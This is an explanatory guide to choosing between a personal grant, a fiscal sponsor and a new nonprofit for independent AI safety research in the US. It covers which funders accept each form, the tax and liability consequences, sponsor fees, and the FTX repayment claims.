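# Personal grant, fiscal sponsor or own nonprofit: choosing a legal form for independent AI safety research

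## What are the three options, and which funders accept each?

An independent AI safety researcher works on preventing harm from advanced AI systems without a post at a university, company or established institute. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, and every grant needs a legal recipient. Under US law, a funder usually has three options. It can make a personal grant to the researcher. It can pay a fiscal sponsor, which is an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status. Or it can pay a nonprofit corporation that the researcher has founded.

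The choice of legal form affects tax, liability, overhead and hiring. It also determines which funders can support the work, because US tax law limits different kinds of donor in different ways. Open Philanthropy, a very large funder of AI safety work, became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a well-known place for individuals to apply, announced its closure in August 2026.

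### One $100,000 grant by each route

Suppose a funder agrees to pay $100,000 for a year of one researcher's work on detecting deception in language models.

With a personal grant, the researcher signs the agreement in her own name and the funder pays the whole sum into her bank account. She has no employer and handles the tax herself. She divides the money between living costs, computing and travel within any budget the agreement sets, and sends the funder any reports it asks for. If she wants an assistant, she has to hire and pay that person herself.

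With a fiscal sponsor, the funder signs with the sponsor, and the $100,000 becomes the sponsor's money, restricted to the project's purpose. The lawyer Gregory Colvin sorted these arrangements into lettered models, of which A and C matter most here. Under Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, as a laboratory is part of a university. The sponsor keeps its fee, employs the researcher, pays the project's bills and answers to the funder, although she will probably draft the report. Under Model C, she stays legally separate, either as a person or through her own entity. She signs a second agreement with the sponsor, which pays her a grant from the money it received but does not employ her. She reports to the sponsor, and the sponsor reports to the funder. Her own tax can be about the same under Model C as with a personal grant, but the funder has paid a charity, which is the main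 reason some funders want a sponsor.

If a researcher sets up her own nonprofit corporation, it holds the money, employs her, reports to the funder and files its own returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An officer of the corporation, often the researcher herself, signs the grant agreement on its behalf. The board sets her salary and can dismiss her. She does not own the nonprofit, because a charity has no owners.

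Projects can move from one form to another. The team behind the web forum LessWrong had the Center for Applied Rationality as its fiscal sponsor for about seven years, then left for a new charity. The team's fundraising page, Manifund's *lightcone infrastructure*, describes a gradual move in which many of the staff would transfer to the new charity and others would at first work for it under contract from the old sponsor.

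### What 501(c)(3) status allows and forbids

A fiscal sponsor already has 501(c)(3) status, which a new nonprofit has to apply for. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts organizations with charitable, scientific or educational purposes from income tax, and section 170 lets donors deduct their gifts to them. In return, insiders may not take the organization's earnings, though they can receive reasonable salaries. Every 501(c)(3) is either a public charity, which has broad enough support or support from qualifying sources, or a private foundation, which is usually funded by one or a few donors and has to follow stricter rules.

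The limits on political work matter most to people in AI policy. Lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a 501(c)(3)'s activities, and the statute does not define the phrase. A public charity can replace this test with a numerical limit by making an election under section 501(h). It may then spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly charitable spending on lobbying, and lower percentages of anything above that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A nonprofit that spends $100,000 a year could put $20,000 into lobbying, of which at most $5,000 could go toward urging the general public to press legislators. Nonpartisan analysis of a bill can reach a conclusion without counting as lobbying, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly and does not directly call on readers to act. Private foundations owe a tax on nearly any lobbying they pay for.

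A 501(c)(3) may lobby within limits, but it may not support or oppose a candidate for public office at all, including in published statements. A Model A project is part of its sponsor, so both rules apply to it, and its lobbying counts toward the sponsor's limit. A researcher on a personal grant can campaign as a private citizen with her own time and money, but a charity that funds her must ensure that its grant isn't used for campaigning.

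### Whom a funder may legally pay

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. Section 4966 of the tax code treats any payment from such an account to a "natural person" as a taxable distribution. The charity that runs the account owes 20% of the payment, or $20,000 on a $100,000 grant, and a manager who knowingly approved it owes a further 5%, up to $10,000. No paperwork avoids the tax, so a donor whose giving money is in a donor-advised fund cannot make a personal grant from it.

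Private foundations can make personal grants, but Section 4945 puts a 20% tax on grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes unless the IRS has approved the foundation's procedure in advance. The selection must be objective and nondiscriminatory, and the grant must be a scholarship or fellowship, a prize, or money to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or similar product, or improve a scientific or similar skill. Independent research fits best under the specific objective or the report. The IRS approves the procedure rather than each grant, so a foundation that regularly funds individuals can get approval once.

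Public charities have the most freedom. They need no advance approval, but the grant must serve their charitable purpose. Under a 1956 IRS ruling (Revenue Ruling 56-304), they should keep records of each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how they chose the recipient, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's insiders or donors.

A donor-advised fund or a foundation without an approved procedure can still support an individual's work by paying a public charity that acts as sponsor. The sponsor must have real control over the money and who receives it. If it only forwards a check to someone the donor picked, the IRS can treat the payment as the donor's own grant to that person. Wealthy people can also give from a personal account or an ordinary company. The limits above don't apply to these gifts, but the donor gets no charitable deduction for a gift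 to an individual.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF is an example of how a public charity uses its freedom in grantmaking. It was one of the funds of EA Funds, a grantmaking project within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000, about enough to fund one person's work for part of a year.

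Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision to close it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, but other grantmakers have since built large programs for technical research, career transitions and policy. Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge needed to spot neglected ideas, and the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Parikh also cited institutional friction, because many of the grants the managers liked best were legally awkward for CEA. These grants went to individuals or for-profit companies, or funded work close to policy advocacy. They created disproportionate risk and took up disproportionate time, so Parikh began to decide what the fund would consider based partly on what CEA could handle.

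Parikh attributed the departure to preference, describing most LTFF grants as comfortably within CEA's powers and CEA's caution as reasonable, so it would be wrong to conclude that personal grants ended the fund. The successor fund can still make grants to individuals, and CEA is working on smoother procedures for them. Still, the account helps explain why a funder legally free to pay individuals may prefer not to, or may take longer to do so.

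The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, to be distributed mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. They gave about $0.9 million as a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a new full-time team. The managers retired the LTFF name because they thought the fund's reputation belonged to the people who had run it. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid a conflict of interest, since its founder, Oliver Habryka, was also an LTFF manager. One reader commented on the announcement that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, because in such a small field the people who allocate the money will often be friends or former colleagues of those who get it.

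The LTFF has closed, so any guide that still directs individuals to it is out of date. Applicants who had let the LTFF share their proposals did not have to submit a new application to Lightcone Commons.

### Who accepts what at the end of 2026

Besides the two successors, small projects can seek funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Coefficient Giving. SFF recommends grants for its donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn, to make. Coefficient Giving has an open call for people who want to found AI safety organizations, and the terms are in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The terms for Lightcone Commons come from its *Apply for funding* and its launch announcement, Habryka (2026), *Lightcone Commons*.

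| Funder | Legal form an applicant needs | Amounts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Charity status, or a host or sponsor that has it; companies must already exist | $14–28 million in total in the 2026 main round | Six to eight months a round |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $15–25 million in total expected in the first round | A round every three months |
| Transformative AI Fund | None | Typically below $150,000; rarely above $300,000 | Always open; no promised response time |
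| Coefficient Giving, pre-seed | None | $200,000–$2 million for 9–18 months | No fixed dates |
| Coefficient Giving, seed | A legal entity or a 501(c)(3) sponsor, in place or quick to set up | $2–20 million for 18–36 months | No fixed dates |

SFF is the strictest with individuals. A researcher without a charity must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before she applies. SFF publishes grant recommendations, and other entities pay the grants and set any reporting duties. Some of the money evidently comes from donor-advised funds, because SFF warns that their checks can add one to three months to a payment that otherwise takes about 20 business days. Such funds are barred from paying individuals, which probably explains much of the sponsor rule.

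The 2026 main round closed in April, but SFF accepts applications all year and carries late ones into the next round. Each application counts as a request for a "speculation grant", a faster award that guarantees a place in the full round. Most successful applicants receive the money within a month of approval, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had a speculation grant. By default SFF requires grantees to release their results under open licenses, so a researcher should check that a sponsor's intellectual property terms allow this. Companies can also apply, but they must already be incorporated and have a bank account, and SFF generally funds them only in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. It can recommend grants to nonprofits in most countries, though not in those that the US treats as adversaries.

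Lightcone Commons uses the same selection method as SFF and counts Tallinn among its main funders, but it settles the legal form after selection instead of before. A researcher applies as an individual. If she wins support, Lightcone Commons decides whether her work qualifies as charitable and, if so, acts as her fiscal sponsor, which makes the grant legally a sponsored one. It has a nonprofit for charitable donations and a separate company that signs contracts with recipients outside 501(c)(3) status. Several funders can share the cost of one project in proportion to how much each is giving away, and some of them can make only charitable grants. If her work does not qualify as charitable, only the other funders in the round can support her.

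Funders pay the platform's 5% charge on top of the researcher's $100,000. By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first round. Applications close two months before each set of recommendations, and the next set is due around January 23, 2027. If that schedule holds, someone who applies in December 2026 will hear in about April, and funders then have two months to pay. Invited grantors with their own budgets can move faster. Lightcone Commons accepts applicants from anywhere but warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible.

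For a single researcher who needs $100,000, the Transformative AI Fund is the nearest replacement for the LTFF. It takes applications from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project, mostly in technical AI safety and AI governance. It started with only about $1 million, enough for ten such grants, and EA Funds was still raising more. At launch, the fund warned that replies would be slower in the first months and promised a quarterly report with figures before the end of 2026.

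Coefficient Giving's call is open to people without a legal entity, but it is meant for founders. The smallest award is $200,000, twice the amount in the example, and is for developing an idea and building a team, so the call is a poor fit for a researcher who wants support for a year of solo work. Applicants outside the US may wait longer or meet extra requirements, and a for-profit project should be a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Coefficient Giving also does not expect to answer every submission. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research* was once the obvious alternative. It offered roughly $40 million for anything from computing credits to new research organizations, but it closed to regular applications on April 15, 2025. A separate program funds training, mentorship, events and media on AI risk.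 It is open to individuals, with most decisions made within three months, according to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, an AI-written listing whose details applicants should confirm with the funder.

Individuals and teams that have not finished incorporating can also raise money through Manifund, a charity that runs a public fundraising website. It has usually charged 5% of the money raised. Lightcone Commons also draws applications from Manifund, so one Manifund proposal may reach funders on both platforms.

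### Are organizations scarcer than money?

Most of these funders will consider a person with no entity, but much recent writing urges people to start organizations. EA Funds writes in its launch post for the Transformative AI Fund: "What's scarce is organizations." It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving. The argument is that organizations can absorb money by hiring people and running projects, and the field has too few of them. Courses and fellowships already train researchers, but there is much less help for people who want to start an institution. More people will try if early funding makes the attempt less risky, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens.

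The post is also an appeal for donations to a fund for new projects, which may bias it toward finding them scarce. But its point about absorption is sound, because a funder with billions to spend cannot distribute it in $40,000 grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is more than the LTFF gave away in all of its 820-odd grants.

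This argument supports incorporating for a team that will hire, but not for a researcher who will keep working alone. Her nonprofit could use the same $100,000 she could have used as an individual, minus the cost of running a corporation, and it would employ only her. Even for a team, the argument is not a reason to incorporate early, because the Transformative AI Fund and Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants both pay people to test an idea first. Coefficient Giving also warns that some projects would do better inside an existing organization that already has the expertise, reputation and resources. It strongly recommends that would-be founders talk to people already doing the work before they start something new.

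A solo researcher who is unsure whether her project will grow gains little by forming an entity now to stay eligible for Coefficient Giving's larger grants. A seed applicant there needs an entity or a sponsor, or the ability to set one up quickly, so she can wait until she has a colleague to hire.

The forecast of plentiful money is also uncertain. In September 2026 Stan tied the next wave of giving, about $40 billion a year, to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), which also considers the risk of a crash. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.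 Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, are heavily invested in AI. If so, a fall in AI shares would hurt several of the funders in the table at once, while a one-person nonprofit would still have to make its annual filings.

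## What does a personal grant mean for tax and liability?

In the US, a personal grant is nearly always taxable income for a researcher who isn't studying for a degree. It is less clear whether she also owes self-employment tax, the Social Security and Medicare tax that a self-employed person pays on net earnings. On a $100,000 grant, that tax can come to more than $12,000.

### Why the scholarship exclusion rarely helps

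University scholarships are often tax-free, but under the IRS's *Publication 970 (2025), Tax Benefits for Education*, only candidates for a degree qualify for the exclusion. An independent researcher therefore has to report her whole grant as income. Degree candidates can exclude only what they spend on tuition, required fees, and the books, supplies and equipment that a course requires of every student. Rent, travel and research costs don't qualify. A doctoral student also owes tax on any part of a grant that pays her for teaching or research she must do to receive it.

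### When self-employment tax applies

Self-employment tax applies to people with net earnings of $400 or more from a trade or business. The rate is 15.3%, of which 12.4% is for Social Security and 2.9% for Medicare. A self-employed person pays both the employee's half and the employer's half of these taxes.

A fellowship stipend supports the recipient's own study or research and doesn't count as business income. Payment for services counts as wages if the recipient is an employee and as business income otherwise. For Americans who go abroad on the Fulbright program, the IRS's *Fulbright grants* classifies money for study and research as a fellowship and money for teaching or lecturing as compensation.

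The leading case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Spiegelman v. Commissioner* (1994). Marc Spiegelman had a one-year, $27,500 postdoctoral fellowship from Columbia University. He chose his own research subject and had no teaching duties, supervisor or office hours. Columbia had no rights in his results, but it reported the money as "nonemployee compensation", and the IRS asked for self-employment tax. The court ruled for Spiegelman despite Columbia's label, because the money came from the funder's generosity and not from a business he was running.

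Twenty years later, in *Harris He Wang v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014), the U.S. Tax Court ruled against a Harvard doctoral student who had received $35,700 for laboratory work on heart disease from a company whose president was his father. Wang compared the money to a graduate research grant. The court held that the company had paid him to advance its own project, so he was an independent contractor and owed the tax. The opinion isn't a precedent, but it is a fair guide to how the court would treat research that a funder commissions.

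A grant can count as payment for services even if the researcher works unsupervised. In a 1957 ruling, the IRS considered a government foundation's funding of one such researcher. The foundation had reserved rights in any patents, and the IRS concluded that it was mainly paying for services.

Most independent AI safety researchers fall between Spiegelman and Wang. They usually choose their own topic, and a charity that funds them rarely wants to own the results. But the court also found that Spiegelman worked mainly to further his own education and training. That describes someone moving into the field better than an experienced researcher who has lived on grants for five years, a situation neither case dealt with.

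Advisers also differ on whether a grant is self-employment income. The tax writer Julian Block, in *Tax reporting for fellowship awards*, tells science writers to keep fellowships off Schedule C, the form for business profit, because they aren't in the business of receiving fellowships. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* warns individuals that many countries tax a grant that is someone's main income, typically as self-employment income. EY (2017) reports that the IRS revoked a private ruling from 2005 and decided that one payer's stipends to certain research fellows were wages. Private rulings apply only to the taxpayer who asked for them.

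The tax forms a researcher receives are weak evidence of how her grant should be taxed. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC*, revised in December 2026, a funder does not normally have to report a taxable fellowship unless the money pays for services, in which case it counts as wages. Some grantees will owe income tax even though they receive no form. A funder that considers the researcher a contractor will report payments of $2,000 or more on Form 1099-NEC. If she disagrees with that classification, she should have an accountant read the grant agreement before she files. Until then, it is safer to set aside money for self-employment tax.

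### The tax on a $100,000 grant

Suppose the researcher spends $10,000 of her $100,000 on computing and travel that she can deduct as business expenses. Her net earnings are $90,000. Self-employment tax applies to 92.35% of that amount, which roughly makes up for the fact that employees owe no tax on their employer's half:

- $90,000 × 0.9235 = $83,115
- $83,115 × 0.153 = $12,717

The Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings in 2026, according to The Tax Adviser's *Social Security wage base and COLA announced for 2026*, and she earns well below that. She can deduct $6,358, half of the self-employment tax, when she works out her income tax.

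| | Self-employment income | Fellowship stipend |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Research expenses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Self-employment tax | $12,717 | $0 |
| Left before income tax | $77,283 | $90,000 |
| Income that counts for income tax, before the standard deduction | $83,642 | Probably $100,000 |

The difference in the last row reduces the advantage of a fellowship. Someone who tells the IRS that she has no business will struggle to deduct business expenses, so she will probably owe income tax on the full grant. If her top rate is 22%, the extra $16,358 of taxable income adds about $3,600 to her tax, and the saving falls from $12,717 to roughly $9,100. Many self-employed people can also deduct up to 20% of their business income, which narrows the gap further. Self-employment earnings also count toward Social Security benefits, unlike a stipend.

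### Quarterly payments, insurance and retirement

No employer withholds tax from a personal grant. Xero's *Self-employment tax* (2026) explains that a self-employed person who expects to owe $1,000 or more for the year has to make quarterly payments, and the IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* warns that taxable fellowships can require them too. Payments are normally due in April, June, September and the following January. A grant recipient can generally avoid a penalty by paying 90% of this year's tax or 100% of last year's (110% if their income was above $150,000). Basing payments on last year's tax helps someone whose income has just risen.

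A lump sum can also put two years' income into one tax year. One American grantee received 26 months of pay in one calendar year and avoided a very large tax bill through accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period when the person earns it. The rules limit how long a grantee can defer income this way, so asking the funder for installments is simpler.

She has to buy her own health insurance, usually through the Affordable Care Act marketplace. According to the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*, self-employed people can deduct the premiums when calculating their income tax. Someone whose only income is a fellowship generally has no business profit to deduct them from.

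Retirement saving options also depend on whether the grant is self-employment income or a stipend. A self-employed researcher can use an individual retirement account (IRA) or a plan designed for the self-employed, such as a solo 401(k). A researcher with a stipend can contribute to an IRA only if the money counts as compensation. Since 2020 this has included taxable stipends for graduate or postdoctoral study, but an independent researcher with no such position may not qualify.

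These costs belong in the grant application. A researcher who owes self-employment tax and has $10,000 of expenses needs a grant of about $103,200 to keep $80,000 before income tax. Health insurance and retirement saving come out of that $80,000 unless she asks for more. EA Funds has told applicants who need help paying for tax advice to include it in their budgets.

### The answer depends on the country

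Gavin Taylor received an LTFF grant while living in Brazil, and a tax lawyer concluded that it was exempt from tax. Brazil exempts research grants that qualify as donations, as long as the recipient uses them only for study or research, the results bring the donor no advantage, and the money isn't payment for services. Under the grant agreement, Taylor had to spend the money on research but owed CEA no services. CEA staff had said that many grantees paid tax on their grants and that it would be reasonable for Taylor to do so, and the accountant for Taylor's consulting company had expected the grant to be taxable.

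Taylor suspected that the same would hold wherever doctoral students or postdocs can receive tax-free stipends. Australia is a counterexample. It exempts scholarships for full-time students at a school, college or university, but someone learning AI safety research on her own has to pay tax on a grant. Section 776 of the UK's Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005 similarly exempts scholarship income only for people in full-time instruction at an educational establishment. One UK recipient of three grants from another EA Funds fund reported filing as self-employed.

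The Canada Council for the Arts' *Income taxes* explains that the council follows the Canadian tax agency's guidance and reports all its grants on a T4A slip. Artists who aren't self-employed subtract eligible expenses and pay tax on the rest, while self-employed artists use different lines of the return. Research grants have their own rules, so a researcher can't simply follow the instructions for artists.

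EA Funds has linked to tax notes for the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, but it last reviewed them between 2019 and 2021. They are too old to use for current rates.

### What the researcher is liable for

The researcher is personally responsible for meeting the terms of the grant agreement. If she spends money outside the agreed purpose, the funder can ask for it back, and she may have to repay it from her savings. If the funder is a private foundation, Treasury rules require it to take reasonable steps to recover the money. She is also personally responsible for contracts she signs, such as an office lease, and for harm she causes, such as libeling someone in a report or damaging a company's servers during a security test.

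Some researchers consider forming a single-member limited liability company (LLC), which has one owner. If the LLC signs a contract, the other party can usually claim only against the company's assets, so the researcher's savings are protected if the company can't pay its rent. The LLC doesn't help if she signed the grant agreement in her own name or personally guaranteed the lease, and a court may ignore the company if she mixes its money with her own. She also remains liable for her own wrongful acts. Limited liability is less useful to a solo researcher than to someone whose colleagues' mistakes could cost them money.

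An LLC doesn't normally change the tax either. Credit Karma's *What is self-employment tax?* notes that an owner whom the IRS treats as a sole proprietor still owes self-employment tax. Taking the grant through a company may also weaken the argument that it is a fellowship, since a fellowship is for an individual's own study or research. An LLC has no charitable status, and it costs money to keep. California, for example, charges most LLCs at least $800 a year.

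Professional liability insurance can pay for a lawyer and a settlement if someone claims the researcher's work caused them a loss, and some policies cover libel. But insurers typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and an ordinary policy won't repay a grant she misspent.

### The FTX repayment claims

A researcher can face a demand for repayment even if she has done nothing wrong. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded many independent AI safety researchers in 2022 through its charitable arm, which ran the FTX Future Fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after stealing billions of dollars from its customers. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, described researchers who lost money they had counted on and others who tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

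US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some payments the company made before it collapsed. Early advice to grantees was that anyone who had been paid by one of the bankrupt FTX companies since about August 11, 2022 would probably get a demand for some or all of the money. It mattered which entity had paid, because the FTX Foundation's nonprofit corporation wasn't then among the bankrupt companies, but some grants had come from companies that were.

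Organizations repaid large sums. The charities Effective Ventures US and Effective Ventures UK, which then housed CEA, returned about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative announced after its settlement that it had also returned all its FTX funds. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set aside its entire $1.25 million grant to return, according to its *Funding from FTX* (2022).

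Individuals seem to have had an easier time. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, received two grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, she recalls getting a single email that claimed to come from the FTX estate, which she ignored because it looked like a scam. Nobody followed up. She later decided that the unspent 20% wasn't hers and tried for months to return it, but got no reply. FTX had also told her that she owed no tax on the grants, but she didn't believe this and counted the tax as money already spent.

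In the US, the FTX estate had two years to sue grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* says that grantees should be safe after November 2024 unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there is six years, but doubted that the estate's lawyers would pursue a small grant so far away.

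The expense of suing individual recipients probably protected them more than any legal right did. *Habryka's Quick takes* drew attention to the court filing on the Effective Ventures US settlement. According to a commenter there, the estate's lawyers wrote that suing many of the smaller recipients of money passed on by the charity would have been uneconomical. None of the individuals quoted here describes a lawsuit, but the estate may still have sued some recipients or settled with them privately. An LLC might not have helped much, because an estate can sometimes pursue money that a company has passed on to its owner. Grantees should note which entity pays them and keep records of what they spend.

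### What she gains and what she gives up

Personal grants can be quick. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a grants program whose application form takes 15 to 30 minutes. Applications for the 2025 round closed on August 15, and the program aimed to pay winners by November 1. Most grants were likely to be between $5,000 and $50,000. A researcher with a personal grant pays no sponsor fee and doesn't need a board or employer to approve how she spends her time.

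She also usually owns what she writes and builds, whereas an employer normally owns the copyright in work that employees do as part of their job. Funders can still attach conditions, such as open-license requirements like SFF's. Astral Codex Ten planned to ask some grantees to sign over a claim to future shares if their project became a startup, although they could opt out for a good reason.

However, a grantee has no paid leave, employer retirement contributions or employer health plan, and she usually can't claim unemployment insurance when a grant ends. A first grant is also weak evidence that a second will follow, because funders sometimes support someone they think is unlikely to succeed for a few months to see whether the work suits that person. One American grantee quit a job only after the first one-year grant was final, then secured each renewal well before the money ran out. Someone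 with a family or little savings would do well to do the same, applying for the next grant while several months of the current one remain.

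## What does a fiscal sponsor do, charge and put at risk?

A fiscal sponsor takes over much of the paperwork that a personal grant leaves to the researcher, and it lets her receive money from funders that can pay only charities. In return, it keeps a percentage of her funding and makes the final decision on how she spends the rest.

### How Model A and Model C work

Under Model A, which makes the project part of the sponsor, the researcher and the sponsor first agree that her work fits the sponsor's charitable purpose. When the $100,000 arrives, the sponsor records it in a fund reserved for the project and moves its fee from that fund to its general budget. The sponsor withholds tax from her salary and usually leaves daily management to her. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026) notes that a project director typically acts as the sponsor's agent. If she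 orders computing time, the sponsor is the customer and pays the bill from the project's fund.

Under Model C, the researcher stays legally separate from the sponsor and starts by submitting a proposal. The sponsor decides whether the work serves its charitable purpose before signing a grant agreement with her and accepting donations for the project. Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*. That would be awkward for a solo researcher, whose largest cost is her own rent and food, so she should ask about it before applying.

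A Model A sponsor is legally and financially liable for what the project does. A supplier with an unpaid bill has to claim against the sponsor, but someone the researcher libels can still sue her personally. Under Model C, her personal liability is about the same as with a personal grant.

### Why the sponsor must control the money

The US tax code doesn't define fiscal sponsorship. It rests on older rules about when a donor can deduct a gift that a charity passes on to someone else. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026) summarizes these rules. In a 1943 case, the Tax Court refused a deduction for payments a donor had earmarked for one particular child. Under a 1963 ruling, the IRS can look past the charity to the final recipient when a donor earmarks a gift. Under a 1962 ruling, the donor can still take the deduction if the charity has "full control of the donated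 funds, and discretion as to their use."

A donor who gives a sponsor $100,000 for a researcher's work can lose the tax deduction if the sponsor has promised to give the researcher the money whatever she does with it. The donor can normally keep the deduction if the sponsor can refuse to pay, for example because the researcher has abandoned the work. The donor may restrict the gift to the project but can't have a guarantee that a particular person will get it.

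This rule limits how much independence any sponsor can offer. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* says founders keep "autonomy and decision-making authority" while the sponsor provides oversight. That may be accurate day to day, but a sponsor can't sign away its power to intervene. If the board of a Model A sponsor dislikes a project's direction, the board can change it. A Model C sponsor doesn't run the project, but it can stop paying.

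The rule also affects fundraising. Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* warns that appeals for a sponsored project, including a Model C project, must not present gifts to the sponsor as gifts to the person the sponsor will fund. A researcher's donation page should therefore name the sponsor as the recipient and her project as the purpose.

She will probably also need the sponsor's permission to apply for grants. Nonprofit Brief's *Get Your Fiscal Sponsor’s Approval Before Applying for a Grant* (2026) advises projects to get approval for the exact application they plan to send, and to check whether the funder limits the number of applications from one sponsor's projects. Someone who needs a sponsor before applying to SFF should allow time for both the agreement and the approval.

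### Who owns the results, and who can leave

A Model A sponsor owns all the money the project raises and generally the equipment it buys. A Model C sponsor owns donations only until it grants them to the project, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026). The agreement needs a clause on intellectual property because neither model settles every question about it. Without one, a Model A sponsor, as the researcher's employer, will normally own the copyright in her papers and code, while under Model C she will normally keep it.

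Ownership may matter little for a paper that anyone can read and reuse, but it matters more for an unfinished dataset, a software tool that could become a product, or the project's name and web domain. A researcher who brings existing code to a Model A sponsor should list it in the agreement as her own.

She can resign from a Model A sponsor, but she can't take the remaining money as her own, because it belongs to a charity. The sponsor usually transfers the balance to another 501(c)(3), either a new sponsor or a nonprofit the project has formed. Some grants require the funder's consent to the transfer. If the agreement gives her no right to a transfer, the sponsor may be able to keep the money and run the project without her.

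### Sponsors that serve AI safety

Ashgro, a US public charity that specializes in AI safety, is the most obvious choice for a solo researcher. According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro is a Model A sponsor, which means it hires the project lead, and it typically charges 5% to 10% of revenue, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. That is low for Model A, since Northeastern gives the usual range as 10% to 15%, compared with 4% to 9% for Model C. Ashgro names an independent technical researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy organization as strong candidates, and it can work with projects in most countries.

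Rethink Priorities, a research organization with a sponsorship team called Special Projects, offers more help at a higher price. In 2024 it sponsored or incubated seven projects, including the AI research organizations Epoch and Apollo Research, which have since left. It forecast spending of $6.45 million for the seven that year, an average of about $920,000 each. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* now lists a typical starting fee of 14% for new projects and invites expressions of interest. By the end of 2025 the team had received 195 of these, supported 15 projects, brought 114 people onto the projects' staff and obtained 32 US and UK visas for them. A researcher working alone would pay for hiring help she doesn't need, and the team may well turn her down.

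Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety and governance research, hosts a handful of outside teams. Applicants send it a short description of their program, funder and timeline. SparkWell, a program of the charity Anti Entropy, launched with a 7% fee. It is for projects that plan to become independent within 6 to 24 months, so it is a poor fit for someone who expects to stay small. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly helps university research groups with hiring and purchases that are slow or difficult through a university, so it usually doesn't suit independent researchers.

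### The salary from a $100,000 grant

A US employer pays 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare tax on top of an employee's salary, so every dollar of salary costs the project about $1.0765. With a sponsor fee of 7.5%, the middle of Ashgro's range, and no other expenses, the researcher's salary would be:

- $100,000 − $7,500 = $92,500
- $92,500 ÷ 1.0765 = $85,927

After her own 7.65% payroll tax, she would have $79,353 before income tax. That is about $6,500 less than the $85,870 a self-employed researcher would keep with the same grant and no expenses.

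| Sponsor | Fee | Salary from $100,000, with no other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | $83,604–$88,249 |
| SparkWell | 7% at launch | $86,391 |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Up to $79,889 |

Health insurance, retirement contributions and workers' compensation insurance may also come out of the project's money. With a 7.5% fee, $8,000 of these costs would reduce the salary to $78,495. To earn a fixed salary of $80,000 with no benefits or expenses, a researcher needs a grant of about $93,100 ($80,000 × 1.0765 ÷ 0.925). Adding 7.5% to the $86,120 employment cost would leave her slightly short, because the sponsor takes its percentage of the whole grant.

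The fee pays for accounting, payroll, grant administration and legal compliance. According to a job advertisement from Ashgro, its staff have advised projects on which expenses they can claim, invoiced the UK government and worked out how to withhold tax from prizes. In one case they investigated why payments from a set of grants had not arrived, and helped the project through the cash shortage that the grant conditions caused. A self-employed researcher would have to do this work herself or pay someone by the hour.

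For a simple $100,000 grant, an accountant may cost much less than $7,500 a year. The sponsor's fee is easier to justify if the researcher wants to be an employee, has colleagues to pay, or has a funder that can give only to charities. With such a funder, she may not get the grant without a sponsor.

### When a sponsor fails

A sponsored project depends on its sponsor's finances as well as its own. Open Collective Foundation, a US charity that sponsored more than 600 projects, announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve by the end of the year. It stopped accepting donations in March and gave projects until the end of September to spend or transfer their money. Although the closure was orderly, hundreds of groups had to look for another sponsor or legal form at the same time, and those with employees had to find them a new employer.

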